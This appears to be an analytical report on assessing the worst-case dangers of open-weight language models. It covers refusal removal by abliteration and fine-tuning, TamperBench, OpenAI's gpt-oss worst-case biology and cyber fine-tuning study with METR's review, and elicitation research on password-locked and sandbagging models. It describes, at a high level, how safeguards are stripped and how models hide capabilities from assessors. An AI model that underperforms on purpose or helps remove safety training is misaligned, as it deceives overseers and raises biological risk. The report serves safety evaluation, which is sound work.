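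In the Qwen family, the gap grew with model size mainly because the larger models complied with fewer requests before modification. The two smallest models initially complied with about three-quarters of the biological requests, while the two largest complied with about a fifth. Abliteration therefore added much less to the 1.5B model, where the gap was about 0.10, than to the 72B model, where it was about 0.65. The difference in their accuracies, 67% versus 84%, would by itself have produced a much smaller change in the gap.

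People can also remove refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations that contained only safe responses, many of them explicit refusals. Training on fifty of these conversations raised the 8B model's compliance with biological requests from about zero to 74%, and training on a thousand raised it to 86%. A company that customised the weights for an innocent purpose could therefore publish a largely refusal-free variant without knowing it, so an assessor shouldn't assume that every such variant was made deliberately.

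### When removal damages the model

Fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered the answer quality of every model in the study. The 8B model's score on trivia questions unrelated to weapons fell from 0.93 to 0.70. The largest models lost less, with the 405B model falling from 0.97 to 0.92. Abliteration left quality within two points of the original for every model except Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which lost five points. With only 100 questions, this difference could be chance.

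The accuracy scores did not reflect this damage. The fine-tuned 8B model still answered 73% of the biology questions correctly, the same as before. Picking one of four letters is much easier for a model than writing a coherent explanation, and a modification can damage a model's writing without affecting its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

An assessor who tests a damaged variant will underestimate the danger of the weights, because people who download them can choose a method that does less damage. On the 8B model, fine-tuning alone gives an estimate of 0.53, while abliteration gives 0.73. The true difference is probably larger, since the estimator doesn't account for the loss of quality. If the assessor then tested the fine-tuned variant on a long troubleshooting task, the variant might fail because of the fine-tuning, and the assessor might conclude that the original model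 lacked the knowledge.

The smallest Qwen model is the extreme case. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered its accuracy from 51% to 45% and its compliance from 74% to 51%. The estimate fell from 0.38 to 0.23, so the measured safety gap is negative. It is far more likely that fine-tuning damaged this small model than that the safeguards had been making it more dangerous.

Assessors can check for damage by running the same harmless tests before and after refusals are removed, including some that require long written answers. If the scores drop, the assessor should try another removal method, and should treat the model's score on hazardous tasks as a lower bound until one works. Scaling that score up in proportion to the loss on trivia would not be a reliable correction, because nobody knows whether removal damages performance on trivia and virology equally.

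Trying several methods is also worthwhile because none works every time. Abliteration failed on the 0.5B Qwen model because the researchers couldn't find a direction that separated refusals from other answers without disturbing the harmless ones. They also failed to make a good abliterated version of the 405B model, which was too large for their toolkit to modify on their eight high-end graphics processors, so they fine-tuned a compressed version instead. The only results for the largest model therefore come from fine-tuning, which tends to lower quality. A developer testing its own model has better hardware and can keep a refusal-free variant from an earlier stage of training, so it has less excuse for testing a lower-quality one.

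### Problems with the estimator

Multiplying two averages is correct only if accuracy and compliance are unrelated. If, out of 100 hazardous requests, the fine-tuned 8B model could answer 73 correctly and complies with 73, the estimator gives 0.53. The true share answered correctly is 0.73 if the model complies with exactly the requests it can answer correctly, and 0.46 if all 27 refusals fall on requests it could have answered correctly.

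For the abliterated version, which complies with 98% of requests and is 74% accurate, the same reasoning gives a range of only 0.72 to 0.74. The assumption of independence therefore matters little when removal is nearly complete but a lot when it is partial. This is a good practical reason to keep removing refusals until a variant refuses almost nothing.

That calculation still makes an unsupported assumption, because it multiplies accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by compliance with open-ended hazardous requests. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

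Guessing also inflates "effective dangerous capability". On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random gets about 25% right, so if it complied with 95% of requests it would score 0.24. A standard correction subtracts the 25% and rescales what remains, so that random guessing scores 0 and answering every question correctly scores 1. The correction lowers the 1B model's accuracy from 0.57 to 0.43 and the 405B model's from 0.85 to 0.80. The larger model's accuracy is about one and a half times the smaller model's before the correction and nearly twice after it.

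A more serious omission is that these experiments don't include a person using the model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices using language models averaged 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices may have used older models, which would explain some of the difference, but they seem to have gotten only part of what the models could offer. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no clear benefit for novices, also suggests this.

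The estimator could include a third factor for the share of a model's correct answers that a user can put into practice. Nobody has a good estimate of that share, which would surely be higher for a trained biologist than for a novice. Because the score leaves it out, a score of 0.81 doesn't mean that the model provides 81% of the help someone would need to make a weapon. The score is more useful for comparing versions of one model, where the user can be held constant.

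The accuracy term is also less useful for newer models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, already scored 85% on WMDP's biology questions. If a much more capable model scored 95%, its estimate could be at most about 0.10 higher. An assessor can keep the multiplication but should replace the easy questions with harder ones, preferably on practical work.

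Because the models are old and had fairly simple safeguards, their scores are limited evidence about current releases. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern. Only newer experiments can show whether refusals can still be removed without much loss of capability.

### Newer evidence

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of modification to 21 models with released weights, none larger than 8B parameters. For each pairing of model and modification, it kept the most harmful result from 40 settings. It scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

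A result counted only if the modified model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without such a limit, a search for the highest harmfulness score can select a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be useful. When the researchers dropped the limit, one modification lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The modified model appeared harmful by the usual measure, but a model that has lost most of its general knowledge probably can't help much with biology.

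Even with the limit in place, the worst result for each of the 21 models was above 0.74, including five variants with defences meant to survive modification. The ordinary 7B to 8B models reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Preliminary tests on larger models gave similar results, with 0.88 for Qwen3 32B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B, so there's no sign that size protects a model.

Mistral 7B Instruct is another example of why the score after removal matters more than the gap. It scored 0.64 before modification and 0.90 afterwards. The gap was modest because the original model was already so permissive, but the modified model was among the most harmful in the study.

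Hossain and colleagues also compared two starting points for modification: chat models and their base models, which haven't had the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse. Among the Qwen3 models, the base versions usually ended up more harmful, though not by much in the worst case. Among the Llama 3 models, the chat versions usually did, apparently because their answers were better. A developer that plans to publish both versions should modify and test both.

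The 10% limit is a sensible precaution, but it may miss some damage. When a modification lowered MMLU-Pro by at least 10%, scores for conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions usually fell by that much too. But those abilities may decline even when MMLU-Pro doesn't. In the FAR.AI study, fine-tuning made written answers considerably worse without changing multiple-choice accuracy. The harmfulness score covers some of this because it rewards specific and convincing answers, although a convincing answer can be wrong.

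TamperBench is therefore strong evidence that refusals can still be removed from newer small models, but much weaker evidence about biological capability. Its main score covers harmful requests in general. Changes in that score correlated moderately (0.66) with changes in compliance on the FAR.AI requests about weapons and cyberattacks, so a model could still behave quite differently on biology.

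In an interview, Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, described her team's recent biosecurity study. The team evaluated a few models with released weights and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap, and Guerra thinks many capable actors could do it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that people can easily undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering.

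The interview doesn't name the models or give scores, and "quite comparable" could cover a fairly wide range. Still, it suggests that, as in 2024, refusals can be removed cheaply and leave substantial capability, even though models have improved. Guerra is more cautious about what that capability would let someone do. She points out that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack, and that the attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. Her team can test a model's contribution at particular points, but she says that testing the risk from beginning to end is very hard.

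A score from a model that has only lost its refusals may still underestimate the risk, because a determined group could also train the model to be more capable. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, training OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

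## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study of gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The same day, it published the study by Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI researchers who had tried before the release to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. A later version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

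Developers had usually relied on easier evaluations. Wallace and colleagues cite the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, which estimated possible harms from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates for the released model don't show what an attacker could do by modifying it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) quotes a similar point from the company's earlier comments to the US government, that a rigorous assessment of released weights should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could make, including fine-tuning.

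OpenAI's safety framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be dangerous only in biology and cybersecurity. They judged the model to be far from High capability in self-improvement and doubted that a little more training would change that.

### The assumed adversary

A worst-case estimate has to assume some limit on the attacker, since a group with unlimited money and skill could train its own model instead of using gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled group that can collect data on the dangerous subject and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The group also has the knowledge and infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour what scored well. They assumed the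 group could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

This attacker is far richer than someone who strips refusals from a model for a few hundred dollars. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost about $4 million to $6 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. A group near the top of the assumed range could therefore pay for a training run of that size, but it presumably lacks the expertise, the data and the money for the failed runs that come before a good one. The assumption is still plausible, but it is mostly about skill.

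OpenAI acted as the attacker and applied its best methods, using the same reinforcement learning software that it uses for its commercial reasoning models. Few outsiders have software as good. Wallace and colleagues also note that building some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have. For both reasons, the result should, if anything, overestimate what a novice could achieve with the weights.

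The study's assumptions leave out better-resourced groups, including those with no bad intentions. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases its improved weights. This is a serious omission when assessing the risks of published weights, because anyone could then use the start-up's work.

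### Removing the refusals and training for the task

Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts. The resulting model refused close to 0% of such prompts. With some mild adjustment of the training settings, it kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

GPQA is a multiple-choice test, though, and in experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, such tests did not reveal damage to written answers. The gpt-oss variants' strong results on long written answers about biology are more reassuring.

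Wallace and colleagues next trained the model for a particular domain. For biology, they trained it on biological questions and tasks while it used a web browser, because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. The training data came from public question sets, OpenAI's internal collections and data made for training its web research tool. The public sets included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, which made WMDP unsuitable for evaluating this variant afterwards.

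In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues therefore made extra training data by having o3, a hosted model OpenAI released earlier in 2025, insert errors into existing protocols, and they trained gpt-oss to spot the errors. A sensible attacker would do the same, since an attacker gains most by training on whatever is holding the model back.

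The researchers described all this in general terms and did not release the modified weights. They thought a high-level account would give adversaries little help, and that other developers would benefit from knowing how the test worked.

### How the variants did in biology

OpenAI used four main biology tests, and compared the results with those of people who hold relevant PhDs and have laboratory experience.

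The questions in Gryphon Free Response require long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. Another language model grades the answers against detailed rubrics that OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. The two also created a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people normally learn only by doing the work or by knowing others in the field. In ProtocolQA, the model reads a published laboratory procedure containing a mistake, along with a description of what went wrong as a result, and has to work out how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses procedures that experts wrote down from their own work and that are not available online.

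Wallace and colleagues give the scores of the separate variants only in charts. The percentages below come from a published summary that transcribes those charts, and some may be slightly off.

| Test | Expert baseline | Refusals intact | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
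| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 |

The 0 on Gryphon Free Response is the clearest example in the study of what a test of the released model can hide. The model refused every question, so by the older method a developer would have reported no hazardous capability at all on this test. Without refusals the same model scored about three times the approximate expert baseline. (Rival open models already scored in the same range.)

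If that had been the only test, it would have been hard to argue for a release. But the questions test written knowledge, and someone making a biological agent also has to work out why an experiment failed. The model was much weaker at this. On ProtocolQA, even the fully trained variant scored only about half the expert baseline of 54%, despite extra training data aimed at this skill, and well below the median expert, whom OpenAI puts at 42%. On TroubleshootingBench, it scored more than 10 percentage points below 36.4%, the score that the top fifth of experts reached.

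The tacit knowledge result is less clear because there are two expert baselines. The 80% in the table is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every version of gpt-oss in the table beat that. Whether the model counts as expert on this test therefore depends on which baseline is used.

OpenAI's documents also describe the 54% ProtocolQA baseline inconsistently, as the experts' 80th percentile in Wallace and colleagues' paper and as the experts' consensus in the model card. The model scores below the baseline under either description, so the difference doesn't matter here, though it would for a model that scored 50%.

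### Lost refusals, browsing and biological skill

The fully trained variant gained 71.5 points on Gryphon Free Response. Removing the refusals added 62.5 of those points, browsing added 4.4, and the biology training added only 4.6.

On the other three tests, removing refusals did not help because the model rarely refused their questions, most of which are harmless on their own. The tacit knowledge score rose by 8.4 points with browsing and only another 0.3 with biology training. On ProtocolQA, the training added 2.6 points, or about three more correct answers out of 108. On TroubleshootingBench, where OpenAI compared the models and experts on 52 questions, the gain was 1.1 points, or about half a question.

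These subtractions depend on the transcribed scores, but Wallace and colleagues also conclude that most of the biology variant's improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser. The improvement in skill was so small that it could be noise on most of the tests.

SecureBio's external tests support the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues ran four of them with SecureBio: a text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of working with certain human pathogens, a test of common molecular biology methods, and a set of questions on rare expert knowledge. Their summary gives these scores, again in percent.

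| SecureBio test | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text only | 42.2 | 38.2 | 36.4 | not given |
| Human pathogens | 48.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 49.0 |
| Molecular biology | 47.9 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 47.5 |
| Rare expert knowledge | 42.0 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 54.8 |

After the biology training, three of the four scores were slightly lower than with browsing alone, and the average fell from 47.6% to 46.7%. The model did best on virology with neither browsing nor extra training, although the total drop was about six questions out of 101.

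The variant with the most dangerous training wasn't always the most capable one. An assessor who tests only the final variant could miss a higher score from an earlier one. It would be safer to test every variant and take the highest score on each test. Because scores are noisy, this will exaggerate capability a little, but overestimating is better than underestimating in a worst-case estimate.

The extra training may have added so little because gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, which left little more to bring out. Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted improvements for this reason. Another possible explanation is that their biology data was too small or not good enough, which they list among the study's limits. The scores don't show which explanation is right. If the first is right, the estimate is close to the true worst case, but if the second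 is right, someone with better data could go further.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss also came closer to o3 than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the model underperforms o3, and it clearly does on OpenAI's two troubleshooting tests. But in the body of the paper, OpenAI describes the two models as comparable on SecureBio's tests. On the three tests for which both have scores, gpt-oss averaged 50.1% and o3 averaged 50.4%. SecureBio also tried longer tasks, such as biological design and work with software tools, and had people question the models directly. According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded from its whole assessment that gpt-oss remained below o3 in reliability and depth. That broader judgement is probably more informative than the average of three question sets, but OpenAI published no scores for it.

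### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. The model had a web browser and a terminal with standard security tools, and the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

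The training raised the score on those professional challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the trained variant scored 3 percentage points below o3. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful solutions from another OpenAI model and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. Neither method added more than 4 points.

The researchers also used five cyber ranges, which are practice networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. The researchers expected a human professional could solve all five, so the scores are good evidence that the models lacked important skills. But because every model scored zero, the test can't show whether the training brought the model any closer to success.

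Removing refusals and adding browsing, which had helped most in biology, did little in cybersecurity. The original model never refused a task in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. Since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in such general skills, the researchers weren't surprised that training on a few hundred hacking exercises didn't fix these problems.

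Refusals mattered only on Gryphon Free Response, the one test with openly dangerous questions. They made almost no difference on the other three biology tests or on the cybersecurity tests, so the results don't show that refusals matter in biology but not in cybersecurity. Capture-the-flag exercises are games that security students play, and a model has no particular reason to refuse them. A cybersecurity test made of requests to attack real companies would probably have produced plenty of refusals, and a refusal-free variant would then have mattered as much as it did on Gryphon.

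### What the experiment could have missed

Wallace and colleagues tested a checkpoint from near the end of training, while the model card reports scores for the release version. They describe the two versions' capabilities as similar, and the visible differences are minor. For example, the paper's text puts the trained gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, while the model card and the transcription of the paper's own chart put o3 ahead. A one-point difference is not meaningful on such a test. Still, a developer with enough time should repeat the main tests on the exact weights it intends to publish.

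The training data is a bigger concern, and the researchers call it relatively small and incomplete. It included many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. The biology data relied partly on errors that another model had invented, which may differ from the mistakes people make in a lab.

The model also had only simple tools, little more than a browser or a terminal. Other research had already found that splitting a task among several cooperating copies of a model can improve performance, and specialised software might also have helped. People who download the weights can add all of this without training the model further.

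OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, from gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers never restored the filtered documents in their fine-tuning study. They acknowledge that doing so might have increased harmful capabilities more than reinforcement learning did, because many of these capabilities depend on knowledge rather than reasoning. A comparison with another OpenAI model suggested that the reduced biology data had made little difference, which is some evidence that attackers would gain little by restoring it. However, the comparison did not involve training gpt-oss on the missing documents, which an attacker who had them could try.

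For these reasons, the name "worst case" is slightly misleading. The study assumes a strong attacker, and most real attackers would get less out of the model than OpenAI's researchers did. But the experiment shows only what those researchers achieved, and a better method would show that the true worst case is higher. OpenAI recognises this when it describes its cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds.

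The tests were also mostly proxies, and none involved a person trying to do laboratory work with the model's help. The model handles only text, so it couldn't look at a photograph of a failed experiment, which would limit its use in a real laboratory. The study left out qualities such as how often the model makes things up, which might matter a lot to a novice, who can't tell which answers to trust.

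### METR's review of the method

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the outside expert Daniel Kang to comment on the method. METR published its account in October 2025. The review was useful but much narrower than an independent assessment of whether gpt-oss was safe to publish.

OpenAI would consider only recommendations about catastrophic risk that improved elicitation or added tests. Its researchers also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data they could obtain. OpenAI did not ask METR to assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It initially shared an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts and preliminary results from applying the method to o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The reviewers then met with the researchers for what OpenAI describes as a one-hour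 question session.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that also gave OpenAI approval over the published post. METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions, but it did make one material edit. OpenAI asked it to remove a discussion of how the published paper's treatment of thresholds differed from an earlier draft's, because drafts are confidential. That discussion concerned the part of the study that METR found least satisfactory.

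METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Three of the urgent ones dealt with how well the tests brought out the model's abilities:

- train the model on data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA;
- check that the ProtocolQA results were reliable;
- show how scores change with more computing at the time of the test.

METR also asked OpenAI to specify the assumed attacker's resources and to separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability. Its remaining urgent request was for clear criteria defining High capability.

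Some of these led to changes. METR credits OpenAI with adding the invented protocol errors to the training data, fixing an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and rerunning every model on the new version. The review also led to better reporting on refusals. Readers outside OpenAI needed separate results for the refusal-free variant to work out how little the biology training added.

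OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations it received, by both METR's count and its own. METR writes that the model card shows OpenAI adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but the totals in METR's table add up to 8. The difference may be the request for clear criteria, which METR counts as only partly addressed. In the card, OpenAI gives no separate figure for METR but counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers. It acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked urgent.

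### A threshold that nobody outside can check

The study's verdict depends on the request that OpenAI did not fully meet. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as the ability to give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. No benchmark in the study measures that directly, so somebody has to decide which scores, on which tests, would amount to it.

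OpenAI published some numbers, such as the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench that it calls an "indicative threshold", but it didn't publish how many of these marks a model has to pass or whether one low score can outweigh several high ones. The fully trained gpt-oss scored far above the experts on Gryphon Free Response, above a strong individual expert on tacit knowledge, above the average expert's 22% on the virology test, and below the experts on the two troubleshooting tests. A rule that required a model to beat experts on all five tests would place it below High, but a rule that required only three might not.

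METR noticed how heavily the assessment depended on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. One outside reviewer recommended leaving ProtocolQA out of the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that the test gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. OpenAI's decision seems right, but it means that the case for gpt-oss being below High in biology depended mostly on two tests of the same kind of skill.

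When METR asked for the criteria, OpenAI answered that it decides holistically, considering test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence. METR asked again after the paper came out, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning that it had fixed them before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

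Some room for judgement is reasonable. Benchmarks go out of date and contain errors, as ProtocolQA did, and a rigid rule could misclassify a model because of one bad test. A company might also not want to publish which skills it thinks matter most for making a weapon. But registering a threshold in advance is useful mainly because other people can check that it didn't change, and they can't do that if it stays secret. As a practical compromise, METR suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. This seems like the minimum for released weights, because a developer that finds its threshold was too high can't go back and apply a lower one to the same model.

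Without the thresholds, an outsider has to rely on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and gpt-oss did no better than o3 on most tests, so gpt-oss should be below High too. This reasoning works fairly well for a model at or below o3's level. But an outsider can't use it to tell how much better than o3 a model can be before it reaches High, and still has to trust OpenAI's judgement of o3.

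### Why the verdict does not extend to newer models

In August 2025, the study supported the claim that a skilled group using methods like OpenAI's would probably not have turned gpt-oss-120b into something clearly more dangerous than o3. The evidence was strong in cybersecurity, where even the trained model failed every practice network. It was weaker but still decent in biology, because the model remained poor at troubleshooting even after OpenAI trained it to improve. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area.

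In the original abstract, Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The version they prepared for ICLR ends instead with their belief that the net new harm from releasing it is limited. Both statements concern one model, measured against what was available that summer.

The study's results are a reason not to apply its conclusion to stronger models. The domain training added very little skill, so nearly everything the worst-case variant could do was already in the weights or came from a browser. If that is generally true, a more capable starting model will produce a more capable worst case even if attackers never get better at fine-tuning, because the few points that malicious training adds will come on top of a higher score.

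The comparison with o3 is also out of date. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology, only weeks before it released gpt-oss. If open-weight models trail hosted ones by less than a year, weights comparable to ChatGPT agent would have been available by about the middle of 2026. Some accounts say there is no gap, including The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That headline may exaggerate, but a lag of several months would still put the best open models of late 2026 well past o3.

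This matters most for troubleshooting, because weak troubleshooting was the main reason to place gpt-oss below High in biology. The gpt-oss variants scored between 36% and 42% on the text-only virology questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 60% on the full Virology Capabilities Test in late 2026. The two sets of questions aren't identical, but a developer who releases the weights of a model that scores as well as Astra can't assume it will fail at troubleshooting as gpt-oss did.

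Wallace and colleagues had warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability, and that safe releases would then need new approaches, such as weights that resist harmful training and better public defences against biological threats. They also warned against judging each release only by what it adds to existing models, because a series of small improvements could reach a dangerous level without any developer taking a large step.

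Other developers can reuse OpenAI's method more easily than its conclusion. A developer can train its own model in the same way, test every variant during training, and tell outside reviewers beforehand which scores would stop the release. It would need harder troubleshooting questions than those OpenAI used in 2025, and the results might weigh against release.

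## How much elicitation effort is enough

A developer that repeats OpenAI's experiment on its own model has to decide when to stop trying to make the model dangerous. Whenever it stops, its best score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and someone else may get a higher one. A failed attempt shows only that one combination of prompts, tools and training didn't work, and nobody can try them all. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

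*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompts people are using. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well, even if nobody has found that prompt. Showing that a model lacks a capability is therefore hard. It is harder still for released weights, because users could also add capabilities by fine-tuning, which this definition doesn't cover.

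According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't mention the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites METR's work on agentic tasks, which found that changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version. If that holds for biology, a developer could learn more by trying several elicitation methods on one model than by using the same method on several models.

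### Turning a lower bound into a worst-case estimate

A lower bound on a model's capability can't justify a release by itself, since a careless test also produces one. To estimate the worst case, an assessor has to specify the attacker, keep searching until further effort stops raising the score, and leave some margin between the best score and the danger threshold.

The description of the attacker should cover skill, data, computing and time. OpenAI's assumed adversary for gpt-oss had plenty of skill, data and computing, but Wallace and colleagues did not set a time limit for it. This omission is a problem for released weights because a developer may have only a few weeks to test them, while everyone else has years.

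Some developers already accept the principle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that says the developer should scale its elicitation to the resources "available to actors in threat models relevant to each tracked capability". The policy scored 75% on this criterion. According to the review, the policy should also state what resources the developer assumes attackers will have and how much computing it will use for fine-tuning. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether the elicitation matched the attackers' resources.

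The size of the margin depends partly on simple statistics. On TroubleshootingBench, the fully trained gpt-oss scored about 25.7%, or 10.7 points below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%. With 52 questions, the 95% margin of error on such a score is about 12 points in either direction. So if the questions are a random sample of the troubleshooting that matters, chance alone could account for the gap. (The experts answered the same questions, which makes the comparison with them somewhat firmer than this suggests.)

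The margin also has to cover methods the assessor didn't try. Adding a browser raised the gpt-oss score on tacit knowledge by 8.4 points, so an assessor who left it out would have needed a margin at least that large on that test. Che and colleagues compare this with structural engineering, where designers make buildings strong enough to bear several times their intended load. But elicitation is much less well understood than steel, and nobody has worked out how many points of margin a biology test needs. A developer could at least record how much each new method raised the score during its own assessment and set the margin no smaller than the largest recent gain.

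It is also hard to tell when the search has finished. If scores stop rising, the assessor may have reached the limit of the model or only the limit of the method. The best way to distinguish these is to try the method on a model whose limit is known.

### Tests with a known answer

Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by hiding capabilities on purpose. They trained a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden capability without the password. Suppose the locked model scores 20%, the password raises this to 60%, and elicitation reaches 50%. Elicitation has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or three-quarters. An ordinary model has no password, so its assessor would see only the 50% and couldn't know that 10 points were missing.

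The most effective method was supervised training, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. On tasks that require long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one subject often recovered performance on others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each.

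The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model as examples, the locked model did better than the weaker one but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many examples it saw. They note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude to elicit hazardous capabilities. The need for good examples is a particular problem in biology, where they take up experts' time, and would be a worse problem for a model that is better than the available experts.

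Without good examples, an assessor can use reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this often worked if the locked model sometimes got the answer right. It recovered much less in maths, where the model started out very bad, because reinforcement learning can only reward right answers that the model produces.

These password-locked models may have been easier to unlock than models that hide capabilities without being deliberately trained to. In a small artificial task, models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it through later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not try to measure what tools or extensive further training could add, so a method that does well in their experiment could still miss some of what people can do with released weights.

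*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models, including prompts with worked examples, anti-refusal training and supervised training. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective, according to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026).

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the exercise harder by turning it into a contest. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other team had to identify which models were underperforming. In the first phase, with 160 person-hours and no ability to train the models, it classified only one of the five correctly. Prompting misled the team badly because even unrelated prompts could raise an honest model's score as much as an underperforming one's.

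When the team could train the models, training on a single correct demonstration exposed one of the two underperforming models. The team ran out of time to try this on the other, but the researchers later confirmed that it would have worked. Anti-refusal training recovered none of the missing performance in either model. Removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove other kinds of underperformance, so an assessor who tests only a refusal-free variant could underestimate what the model can do. Adding some training on correct answers to the same kind of question as the test seems to fix this with little effort, at least for tasks with a clear correct answer.

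The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models, by about 10 points in two cases. It also raised one underperforming model's score by about 35 points on a hacking test where the password added only 13. These gains made it harder to identify the models that were hiding something, which was the aim of the contest, and the team classified only two of the five correctly. Whether training uncovered an ability or taught it matters less to an assessor of released weights, because anyone who downloads the weights could do the same training.

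Some gains from elicitation don't reflect real ability. Several models became nearly unbeatable at noughts and crosses after seeing one winning game, but only because their opponent always played the same moves. An assessor should therefore train on one set of questions and test on another.

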